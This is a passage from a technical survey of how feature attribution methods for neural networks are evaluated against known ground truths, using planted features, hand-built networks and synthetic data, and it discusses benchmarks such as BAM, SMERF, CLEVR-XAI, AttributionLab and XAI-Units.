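Fine-tuning on random masks does not remove the redundancy problem. If columns x₁ and x₂ are identical and the model is f = x₁, some fine-tuning examples will lack x₁ but still have x₂. The model can then learn to use x₂ when x₁ is missing, so removing x₁ may not reduce performance, as in ROAR. ROAD does not change the weights, so removing x₁ could still reduce performance, but only if the filling method does not reconstruct x₁ from x₂.

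## Images and texts with planted features

Removal tests are unreliable when features are redundant because nobody knows which of those features the model uses. A ground truth to compare attributions against would solve this problem. For photographs, the obvious candidate is a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object.

### Boxes and the pointing game

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object the model named. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing at the centre of the image does well, since the object is usually there. Some papers use the term "pointing game" for any comparison with the object's outline, such as intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the outline divided by the number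 in either.

Both versions penalise a faithful map when the model relies on the background, as the wolf classifier does with snow. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that find a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape, where there is no object to outline. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A faithful map would leave out the bat and score zero. They object that such scores depend on the correctness of the model as well as that of the map.

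### Forcing reliance or ruling it out

An experimenter who controls the training data can plant a feature to influence what the model learns to use. Suppose every X-ray of a cancer patient gets a watermark. The watermark predicts the label perfectly, but a tumour may predict it nearly as well, and the network's accuracy will be high whichever it uses. To find out which it uses, the experimenter has to test the network with and without the watermark. If the network labels healthy X-rays "cancer" once they have the watermark, it relies on the watermark. If it still identifies cancer patients accurately without the watermark, it doesn't need the watermark.

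Researchers try to rule out reliance on a feature by planting it equally often in every class, so that it carries no information about the label. They also need to check that the network ignores the feature, because a network may react to a useless one.

If researchers don't check which features a model uses, their ground truth may be wrong. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from birds in pictures where the background always matched the animal, and they treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone or both. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right. They add that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole,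 so the background still contains information about the animal, a problem similar to mask leakage.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces a benchmark called BAM, built from two collections of photographs. Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears equally often in every scene across the 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both models on images with parts missing.

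| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The two figures near 10% follow from the design, because neither the object nor the scene predicts the other. The figures of 95.5% and 93.1% are informative because they show that neither network needs the part of the image that the other has to classify.

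BAM's three scores all use g, the average attribution within the object's region. Before computing g, Yang and Kim scale each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and discard negative values.

- Model contrast is the average g for the object network minus the average g for the scene network. A high value is better. Taking the difference prevents a method from doing well simply by giving everything a low score.

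- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the region less attribution with the object there than with the original scene. Random regions score about 50%.

- Input independence uses a dog patch δ that Yang and Kim adjust until the network's outputs are almost the same with it as without it. The score is the share of images with |g(x + δ) − g(x)| / g(x) < 0.1.

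Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution methods, while guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks. Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored best on input dependence. On input independence, most other methods changed the region's attribution by more than 10% in over 80% of images. Plain gradients did well on input dependence and input independence but poorly on contrast, so here too the ranking of methods depends on the score used.

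The input independence score can penalise a correct map. For example, if f = x₁ − x₂ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the output stays at 0. Gradient times input changes from (1, −1) to (2, −2), which sums to the output both times, but the attribution appears to double once negative values are removed. Similarly, a patch may leave the output unchanged because it contains evidence for and against the class that cancels out. As in stability tests, a method that returned the same map for every image would also get a perfect score.

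Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance by degrees. They pasted a dog into all images of one scene class, bamboo forest, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The more classes have dogs, the less a dog should help a model recognise a bamboo forest. Grad-CAM's contrast scores closely followed the loss of accuracy when the dog was removed. But that loss was 14 to 21 percentage points with dogs in up to six classes and at most 2 points with dogs in seven or more, so the close match mainly shows that Grad-CAM distinguishes two levels of importance rather than ten.

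### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

Zhou and colleagues make a model rely on a planted feature by weakening the link between the original image and its label. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then apply a manipulation, such as a watermark, according to the new label. A model that ignores the manipulation has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the original image gives no information about the new label, so any model that does much better than chance must be using the manipulation. On a test set of 200 images, the probability of getting 95% right by chance is below 10⁻⁴³.

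The score is the share of attribution inside the region F that the manipulation can affect:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over F, divided by Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

F must cover the manipulations for every class. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM and the dog-and-bird study for overlooking such cases.

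They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks at r = 0.5, each with one of five manipulations: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these Attr% should be close to 100%. None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP had the highest average, at 69%. The manipulated region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

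A perfect attribution map might fall slightly short of 100%, because accuracy constrains only the predicted class, not the score. For example, the class score could be 10w + b, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and b is some property of the bird between −1 and 1. The sign of the score would always match w, but up to 1/11 of the attribution would belong to the bird. A network trained on random labels may well learn such a dependence by memorising individual birds, but this would hardly explain a gap of 31 points.

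The maps also identified a watermark better when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each manipulation was, for example by changing the watermark's font size, and only SHAP with the watermark improved consistently as the watermark became more visible. This improvement is of little use to users, who need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

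A further experiment raised r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became informative again. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley formula to calculate that the manipulated region should receive at least 1.5 − r of a perfect classifier's attribution. Many maps fell below this bound. At r = 1, however, a network could classify the birds without using the watermark, and the formula would still give the watermark at least half the attribution. The calculation treats the watermark as sufficient because it determines the label in the data, whether or not the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues call this consequence counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable, so the correct attribution is firmly established only at r = 0.5.

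They applied the same idea to beer reviews with random labels, changing every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Networks with an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each word, classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, so the attention weights were almost useless for finding the only words that predicted the label.

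### Rules that involve several objects

A watermark is a single cue in a single place. Kim and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model combines several. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 combinations of objects, and a rule assigns a label to each. Under the simplest rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. One of the five complex rules is:

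- with the large box, the label is 1 if the small box is also present and 0 if it isn't;
- without the large box, the label is 0 for an A and 1 for a B.

Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each rule and tested it on new images of every combination the rule covers. Near-perfect accuracy on all of them is a strong check that the network learned the rule, because some combinations differ in only one object. They measured the shares of each map's attribution that fell on relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted the map as successful if the relevant share exceeded 0.5.

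Under the two simple rules, the share on relevant objects averaged above 0.5 for most methods, but not for plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation or deconvolution. Even the better methods got worse when irrelevant objects were present, and only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination. Under the complex rules, the share fell for all methods, and the best ones barely reached 0.5 on average. Integrated gradients highlighted practically every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from the maps which rule the network had learned.

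The black background probably helped some methods. As with MNIST digits, gradient times input and integrated gradients can automatically give black pixels zero attribution, so all of the attribution goes to the objects. Plain gradients don't have this advantage. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, the worst-case scores of all methods fell far below 0.5, even for the simple rules.

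The ground truth for the complex rules also depends on how relevance is defined. Under the rule above, an image with an A and the large box has the label 0, and SMERF counts the box as relevant and the A as irrelevant. But removing the box leaves the label at 0, because the A alone also gives 0. Occlusion would therefore be right to give the box no credit for this label, and SMERF would count that as a failure. Such conflicts may account for some of the decline from simple to complex rules, but they cannot explain maps that highlight everything.

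### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues avoid the one-object problem by asking different questions about the same image, so that the correct region depends on the question. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 computer-generated images of three to ten coloured shapes on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the sphere. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 complex ones, which involve counting or comparing objects and can have several plausible regions.

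The model is a relation network, which combines image features with a representation of the question and processes them in pairs. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues score a map by its mass accuracy and its rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of attribution inside the region. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region.

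| Method | Mass accuracy, all simple questions | Mass accuracy, large objects only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Grad-CAM and deconvolution performed by far the worst on CLEVR-XAI, although Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM. BAM's objects take up a third to half of the image, while many of the shapes in CLEVR-XAI are small, which could put Grad-CAM's coarse maps at a disadvantage.

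These are each method's best results after Arras and colleagues tried many settings on the benchmark itself. Ordinary users have no ground truth for choosing such settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey reference input and only 0.27 with a black one. A grey reference input automatically gives the grey surface almost no attribution, just as the black background gets almost none in SMERF. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower at the noise levels its developers recommend. The best way to merge the three colour channels was usually to add up their squares, which by itself raises the mass accuracy of a map that is roughly right. If half the pixels are in the region and score 3 while the others score 1, squaring the scores raises the region's share from 75% to 90%.

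LRP's success is surprising because its best version used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, and Sixt and colleagues had shown that this rule produces maps that don't depend on the class being explained. CLEVR-XAI can't detect that fault, because the correct region for a question about the sphere's material is the sphere, whether the map is meant to explain the answer "metal" or "rubber". The maps can still highlight the object the question asks about, presumably because the question changes which units inside the network are active. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds that object. Testing whether the map explains the answer still requires a weight-randomisation test or a change of class.

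Arras and colleagues defend their ground truth mainly by arguing that a question about colour can only be answered from the object itself, and restricting the test to such questions hardly changed the results. They did not check the ground truth by removing objects. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not show which pixels of the object the network used.

### Shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant artificial words in real texts. They take a dataset such as film reviews, copy some of the examples, insert special tokens and set the label according to a rule. The new examples make the dataset 20% larger. There are three rules:

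- single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1;
- token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also in the text;
- ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also insert single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

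The check uses a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. Models trained with the planted examples got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table shows the results on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM, a network that reads the words in sequence.

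| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients with a mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

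A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other has a precision of 0.50. In the LSTM, gradient times input found the planted token every time when the cue was a single token, but when the cue was a token in context, its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. A method that succeeds with one cue may therefore fail with another, even in the same kind of network, and the best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM.

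The way a token's gradient vector is turned into a score also mattered. "Gradient length" in the table uses the vector's length. Averaging the vector's components instead lowered precision for BERT on single tokens in SST2 from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel.

For the two-token rules, the accuracy check doesn't establish that a model uses both tokens. Every text in the special test set contains both, so a model that used only #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would also get 100%. The single tokens in the training data discourage this, but ruling it out would require a test set with single tokens. If a model did rely on one token, a map that ranked only that token highly would be correct but still score 0.5. The good results for gradient length on BERT suggest that the model does respond to both tokens, and LIME's scores suggest the same for the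 LSTM.

### Cues that nobody suspects

All these benchmarks check whether a map highlights something the experimenter already knows about, but the user of a real model may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied both known and unknown cues, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model did not assign to that class and measured how often the prediction switched to the class. They counted a model as "spurious" if the prediction switched in more than 85% of cases and as "normal" if the rate never exceeded 10% for any class or cue.

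They compared maps by SSIM in three ways.

| Question | Maps compared |
|---|---|
| Does the method find a known cue? | Spurious model on an image with the cue, against a map of the cue alone |
| Would the method arouse suspicion of an unknown cue? | Spurious against normal model, both on images without the cue |
| Does the method raise false alarms? | Normal against spurious model, both on images with the cue |

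When Adebayo and colleagues knew which cue to look for, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation detected the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. These methods could also make a normal model appear to depend on a cue it ignored. On images without the cue, the maps of the spurious and normal models were too similar to reveal the spurious model's reliance on it.

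The last finding reflects the choice of images more than the faithfulness of the maps. If a model uses a hospital tag and the image has no tag, a faithful map has nothing to highlight, except perhaps the empty corner where the tag would have been. Two models that treat untagged images alike should get similar maps for them. Still, a user who never looks at tagged images won't discover that the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue goes with. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which used the dogs and birds, had reported more success for some attribution methods, but the cue was known in advance.

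Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend it for use. Only some had been warned about possible spurious cues. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect that the model relied on a cue. The only method that helped the warned participants was one that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible cues. SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in the study, helped neither group. A map may therefore pass a numerical test for a known cue and still be of no use to the person reading it.

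*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting an unknown cue, and it proposes a score for comparing explanations of all types in this setting.

### Answer keys that are partly guesswork

A planted region shows where the evidence is, but a model may use only part of it. Suppose a network recognises a metal sphere by a bright reflection covering 50 of the sphere's 1,000 pixels. A faithful map that highlights only the reflection has a mass accuracy of 1. Its rank accuracy may be as low as 0.05, because the other 950 of the top 1,000 places go to pixels tied at zero, which may all lie outside the sphere. Intersection over union would also be 0.05. Scores that only penalise attribution outside the region avoid this problem, but they don't show whether the map highlights the right part of the region.

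Planted cues may also be easier to find than natural ones. A watermark has sharp edges and a fixed place, and #0 occurs nowhere else in the language, whereas a scanner might leave a faint difference in contrast across a whole X-ray. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Failures on these benchmarks are therefore more informative than successes, provided the answer key is right and the failure does not come from poorly chosen settings.

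Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Pattern Recognition, criticise many existing evaluations for using "guessed" ground truths. They replace the trained network with a synthetic image classifier, in convolutional and transformer versions, whose pixel contributions they know exactly. They found that attribution methods differed in how well they handled pixels that count for or against a class. Methods also highlighted every instance of a concept when only some affected the output, misrepresented non-linear relationships, and failed to show when an image belonged to a class because something was absent. The last two problems fit what Kim and colleagues found with complex rules and Zhou and colleagues found with missing watermarks. Because *BEAM* doesn't use a trained network, uncertainty about what one had learned can't be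 the cause.

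## Models whose correct attribution is known by construction

A network trained on data with a planted feature may not learn to use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and another at the edge, and the other image had circles instead. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when they contained only the edge shapes. When they contained only the central shapes, it classified one of the two correctly, which is no better than guessing. A benchmark that treated both shapes as the ground truth would have penalised an attribution map for correctly leaving out the central one.

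The remedy in *AttributionLab* is to set the network's weights by hand, so that nothing depends on training.

### A network that counts colours

The images in *AttributionLab* contain patches of several target colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to identify which target colour covers the most pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues built the network in five steps.

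1. Check whether a number x is greater than i: G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)). For whole numbers the result is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise.
2. Recognise a single number N: I_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x)). For N = 5, the input 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, the input 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the input 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0.
3. Recognise a colour (R, G, B): C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2). If all three values match, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If only two match, it is 0.
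4. Count the matching pixels with convolutional layers that add up the detector's outputs. The weights in these layers can be equal, or they can vary in a way that still gives every pixel a total weight of 1.
5. Turn the counts into class probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each count by the sum of all the exponentials.

Pixels of the predicted colour therefore count for the class, pixels of the other target colours count against it, and the background doesn't matter. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image classifier.

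Zhang and colleagues treat every pixel in the patches as equally relevant. This is reasonable for the counts, but we still need a definition of importance even when we know every weight. Suppose the predicted colour has 20 more pixels than the only competing colour, and the softmax receives the raw counts. The predicted colour's probability is then within about two billionths of 1, and removing one pixel changes it by less than four billionths. If we defined importance as the effect of removing a single pixel on that probability, every pixel would score almost zero.

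Each map receives an F₁ score, which combines its precision (the share of attribution on relevant pixels) and its recall (how fully it covers those pixels). A method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | With the background colour as reference input or replacement value | With black |
| LIME | With segments from SAM, a neural network for outlining objects | With segments from an older algorithm (Felzenszwalb) |
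| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values | If one ignores the signs of the scores | On positive or negative scores alone |
| Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation | On positive scores, against a blurred ground truth | Not tested on negative scores |

The result in the first row is less of a success than it seems, because a reference input that matches the background guarantees that no background pixel gets any attribution. The same is true of the grey reference input in CLEVR-XAI. No colour would do this in a photograph. LIME's result similarly depends on being given segments that match the patches.

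Zhang and colleagues also used the colour counter to evaluate perturbation tests. To imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to off-distribution inputs, they added channels that activate on any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and connected them randomly to the counting layers. They then ranked the attribution methods by perturbation tests and by the known correct attributions, and correlated the rankings.

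| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unseen colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unseen colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Unseen colours made all three tests less accurate, and the insertion ranking became unrelated to the correct one. But insertion reached only 0.42 even when the network ignored unseen colours, so unfamiliar inputs cannot be the only cause of its errors.

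### Unit tests for single behaviours

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) adapted unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, to attribution methods. They paired small hand-built networks with generated tables of data. Each network has one behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or computing a logical OR. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

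All the methods did well on the weighted sum. The next table gives the mean squared error for two harder behaviours. In a conflict, one feature cancels the effect of another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In an interaction, one feature sets the weight of another.

| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
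|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

These errors depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues define the correct scores. They set the two features to zero one after the other and credit each with the resulting change, so the order matters. Suppose x adds 3 to the output unless c is 1, in which case the output is 0. When c is 1, removing c first raises the output to 3, and then removing x lowers it back to 0. The correct scores are therefore 3 for x and −3 for c. Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.5 and −1.5, while gradient times input gives zeros because the conflict has switched off the unit. The squared error of the gradient method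 is four times that of the Shapley values, which is roughly the ratio in the table.

For interactions, the benchmark removes the features in the opposite order from the one it uses for conflicts. Suppose x is 2 and c is 1, which gives x a weight of 3 and an output of 6. If c were 0, the weight would be 1. Removing x first lowers the output to 0, and removing c then changes nothing, so the ground truth is 6 for x and 0 for c. But changing c alone would lower the output from 6 to 2, so the order used for conflicts would give 4 to c and 2 to x. Shapley values, which give 4 to x and 2 to c, count as wrong under either order. The perfect scores of the gradient methods on interactions are therefore partly due to the chosen order.

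Lee and colleagues designed another unit test to check whether methods give credit to a feature whose value of zero is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. The test doesn't check this, because its formula for the correct score compares the model's output before and after the feature is set to zero. If the heart rate is already 0, the output doesn't change, so the correct score is 0. Most methods had almost no error on this test, but that doesn't show that they handle such features well.

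The clearest success of *XAI-Units* was finding a fault in Captum, a popular software library of attribution methods. In one hand-built classifier, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class (its score before the softmax). This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these features should get no attribution. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while the other methods had none. DeepLIFT's developers recommend explaining the logits and then applying a normalisation step, but Captum applied that step only when a user explained the probabilities. Explaining the logits reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the missing step reduced it to 0.

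On the trained networks, DeepLIFT's error in the same test was only 0.002, so few people would have suspected a fault. The hand-built network exposed it because the correct answer was exactly zero and the error was very large.

### Image cells that cannot influence the output

A less artificial approach keeps a trained network's weights but cuts some of its connections. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and compute an attribution map for the class of one of them. If the network processes the whole grid, any photograph can affect any class score, so a map for one breed of dog may correctly highlight a different breed in another cell because the two share features.

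Their test, DiFull, rules this out. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own classification head, the part of the network that produces the class scores. Any attribution to another cell is then certainly wrong. The score for a map is

L = positive attribution in the explained cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 1/4. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the explained class in the opposite corner, to detect methods that highlight everything typical of the class whether or not it affected the output.

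Grad-CAM made this error. It weights each channel by the average gradient over the whole grid, so a channel that responds to dogs is highlighted in both corners, even though only one corner can influence the score. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

RISE also did poorly on DiFull, partly because it gives disconnected pixels an attribution that is usually above zero. Hiding such a pixel doesn't change the class score, so RISE assigns it the average class score over all the random masks. Subtracting that average from every pixel's attribution would remove much of the error without changing the ranking of the pixels.

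Occlusion did well, and the backpropagation methods scored nearly perfectly because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. These methods included guided backpropagation, which largely ignores the class it is supposed to explain. DiFull can detect attribution outside the right cell, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot assess how a map distributes its scores within that cell.

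They also found that comparisons between methods are often unfair, because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network while integrated gradients explains all of it. When they applied both to the last convolutional layer in the ordinary grid test, the methods located the right photograph about equally well.

### Known data distributions

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, fix the data distribution instead of the weights. Their library, XAI-Bench, generates tables of features and labels from known formulas, and the experimenter trains ordinary models on them. What the models learn remains uncertain, but the library can calculate exactly what the features that are present reveal about the missing ones. For features with a joint normal distribution, the expected values of the missing features,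 given values x_S for those present, are

μ_M + Σ_MS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

where μ contains the means and Σ the covariances. With the full conditional distribution, one can compute the model's expected output for every set of features, and from these outputs the Shapley values.

The result depends on whether one draws the missing features from their conditional distribution or treats them as independent of the rest. Take f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the independent version gives scores of (1, 0). In the conditional version, knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output to 0.5, so the scores are (0.75, 0.25) even though the model never uses x₂. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for explaining why a model refused a loan and the conditional version for learning about the data, for example which genes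 influence the response to a drug.

The main experiment used correlated features, conditional expectations and a small neural network. Faithfulness here means the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of removing single features.

| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Faithfulness | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR (SHAP for dependent features) | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.036 |
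| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Random control | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.114 |

SHAPR leads the first column, as expected, because it estimates the same conditional values that serve as the ground truth. L2X was no better than random in the first two columns but had the second-best infidelity. The method breakDown came last on two of these measures and first on monotonicity, which checks the order of the changes in output as features are added. However, its monotonicity score was 0.562, against 0.525 for the random control.

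Most methods also became less faithful as features became more correlated, with LIME losing up to about 90% of its score. Part of this decline may come from the test itself, because conditionally replacing a feature removes little information when the other features almost determine it.

A May 2026 benchmark for tabular data also derives the correct attributions from the formulas that generated its data. *AGOP-IxG* uses three tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label, and tests a new method of the same name. The method multiplies each gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training set. This suppresses directions that matter only occasionally. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct scores, and the area under the ROAR accuracy curve for a real income dataset.

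| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Income data, ROAR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 |

No method was best throughout. The new method led in the first three columns and came last in the fourth, although the ROAR differences are tiny. LIME was better than the new method at picking out the top features in the linear task but came last in both nonlinear tasks.

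The new method also gave the least attribution to the irrelevant features in all three tasks, but it may not have been the most faithful. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network fitted all its training labels, including random errors, but classified only 84% to 85% of new examples correctly. It had probably used irrelevant features to memorise some examples, and a faithful map would show that. The benchmark excludes misclassified examples because the network may have used irrelevant features to classify them, but it may also have used such features on examples it classified correctly. A filter that removes unusual gradients could score well by hiding the network's use of these features.

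### Whether a suppressor is important

The correct answer can be in dispute even for a two-feature model with known weights. The standard example follows work by Haufe and colleagues from 2014, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an exact version:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, f = x₁ − x₂ = s

Here s is the signal the model should recover, and d is unrelated noise. For example, x₁ could be a medical measurement that includes background interference, and x₂ a separate reading of that interference. Recovering s requires using x₂ to cancel the noise, but x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

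*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) distinguishes suppressors from confounders, which influence both a feature and the target. A suppressor x₂ has no association with the target until one knows x₁. For example, if x₁ = s + x₂ and x₁ is 3, learning that x₂ is 2 reveals that s is 1.

The argument for calling x₂ important is that the output depends on it. At the input (3, 2) the output is 1, and setting x₂ to 0 changes it to 3. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs to see this dependence, as does someone whose application is rejected because of a wrong value for x₂.

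*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes this meaning of importance, a feature's influence on the model's decision, from a statistical relation to the target. Its benchmark uses the statistical meaning because people often assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target. A doctor who saw x₂ highlighted might look for signs of disease in it, even though it contains only interference.

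*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues against crediting suppressors by considering what people want explanations for. Changing a suppressor does not affect the target in the real world, so advice to change it would not help someone who wants a different outcome. A high score on a protected attribute such as sex does not necessarily mean that the model bases its prediction on sex, because the model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features. In the two-feature example, a real change in d shifts x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output at s, so x₂ affects the output only when it is artificially changed on its own.

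The two definitions give opposite benchmark results. Suppose s and d are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (3, 2).

| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Methods | If importance means influence on the output | If importance means association with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients, all with zeros | Correct | 40% of the attribution is misplaced |
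| (1.25, −0.25) | Conditional Shapley values | Understates x₂ | 17% of the attribution is misplaced |
| (1, 0) | Covariance of each feature with the output | Misses x₂ | Correct |

Conditional Shapley values, which are meant to be true to the data, still assign some credit to the suppressor because it is informative in combination with x₁.

If faithfulness means reflecting what the model uses, x₂ must count as relevant. The objection still holds against reading such a map as information about the disease. It also applies to benchmarks that mark noise features as irrelevant without checking whether the model uses them to cancel something. A method that fails such a benchmark may have explained the model correctly.

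### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

A correct attribution may also fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers people who use attributions to predict how a model behaves near an input. For example, a rejected borrower may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and an auditor whether small changes to a watermark affect the output.

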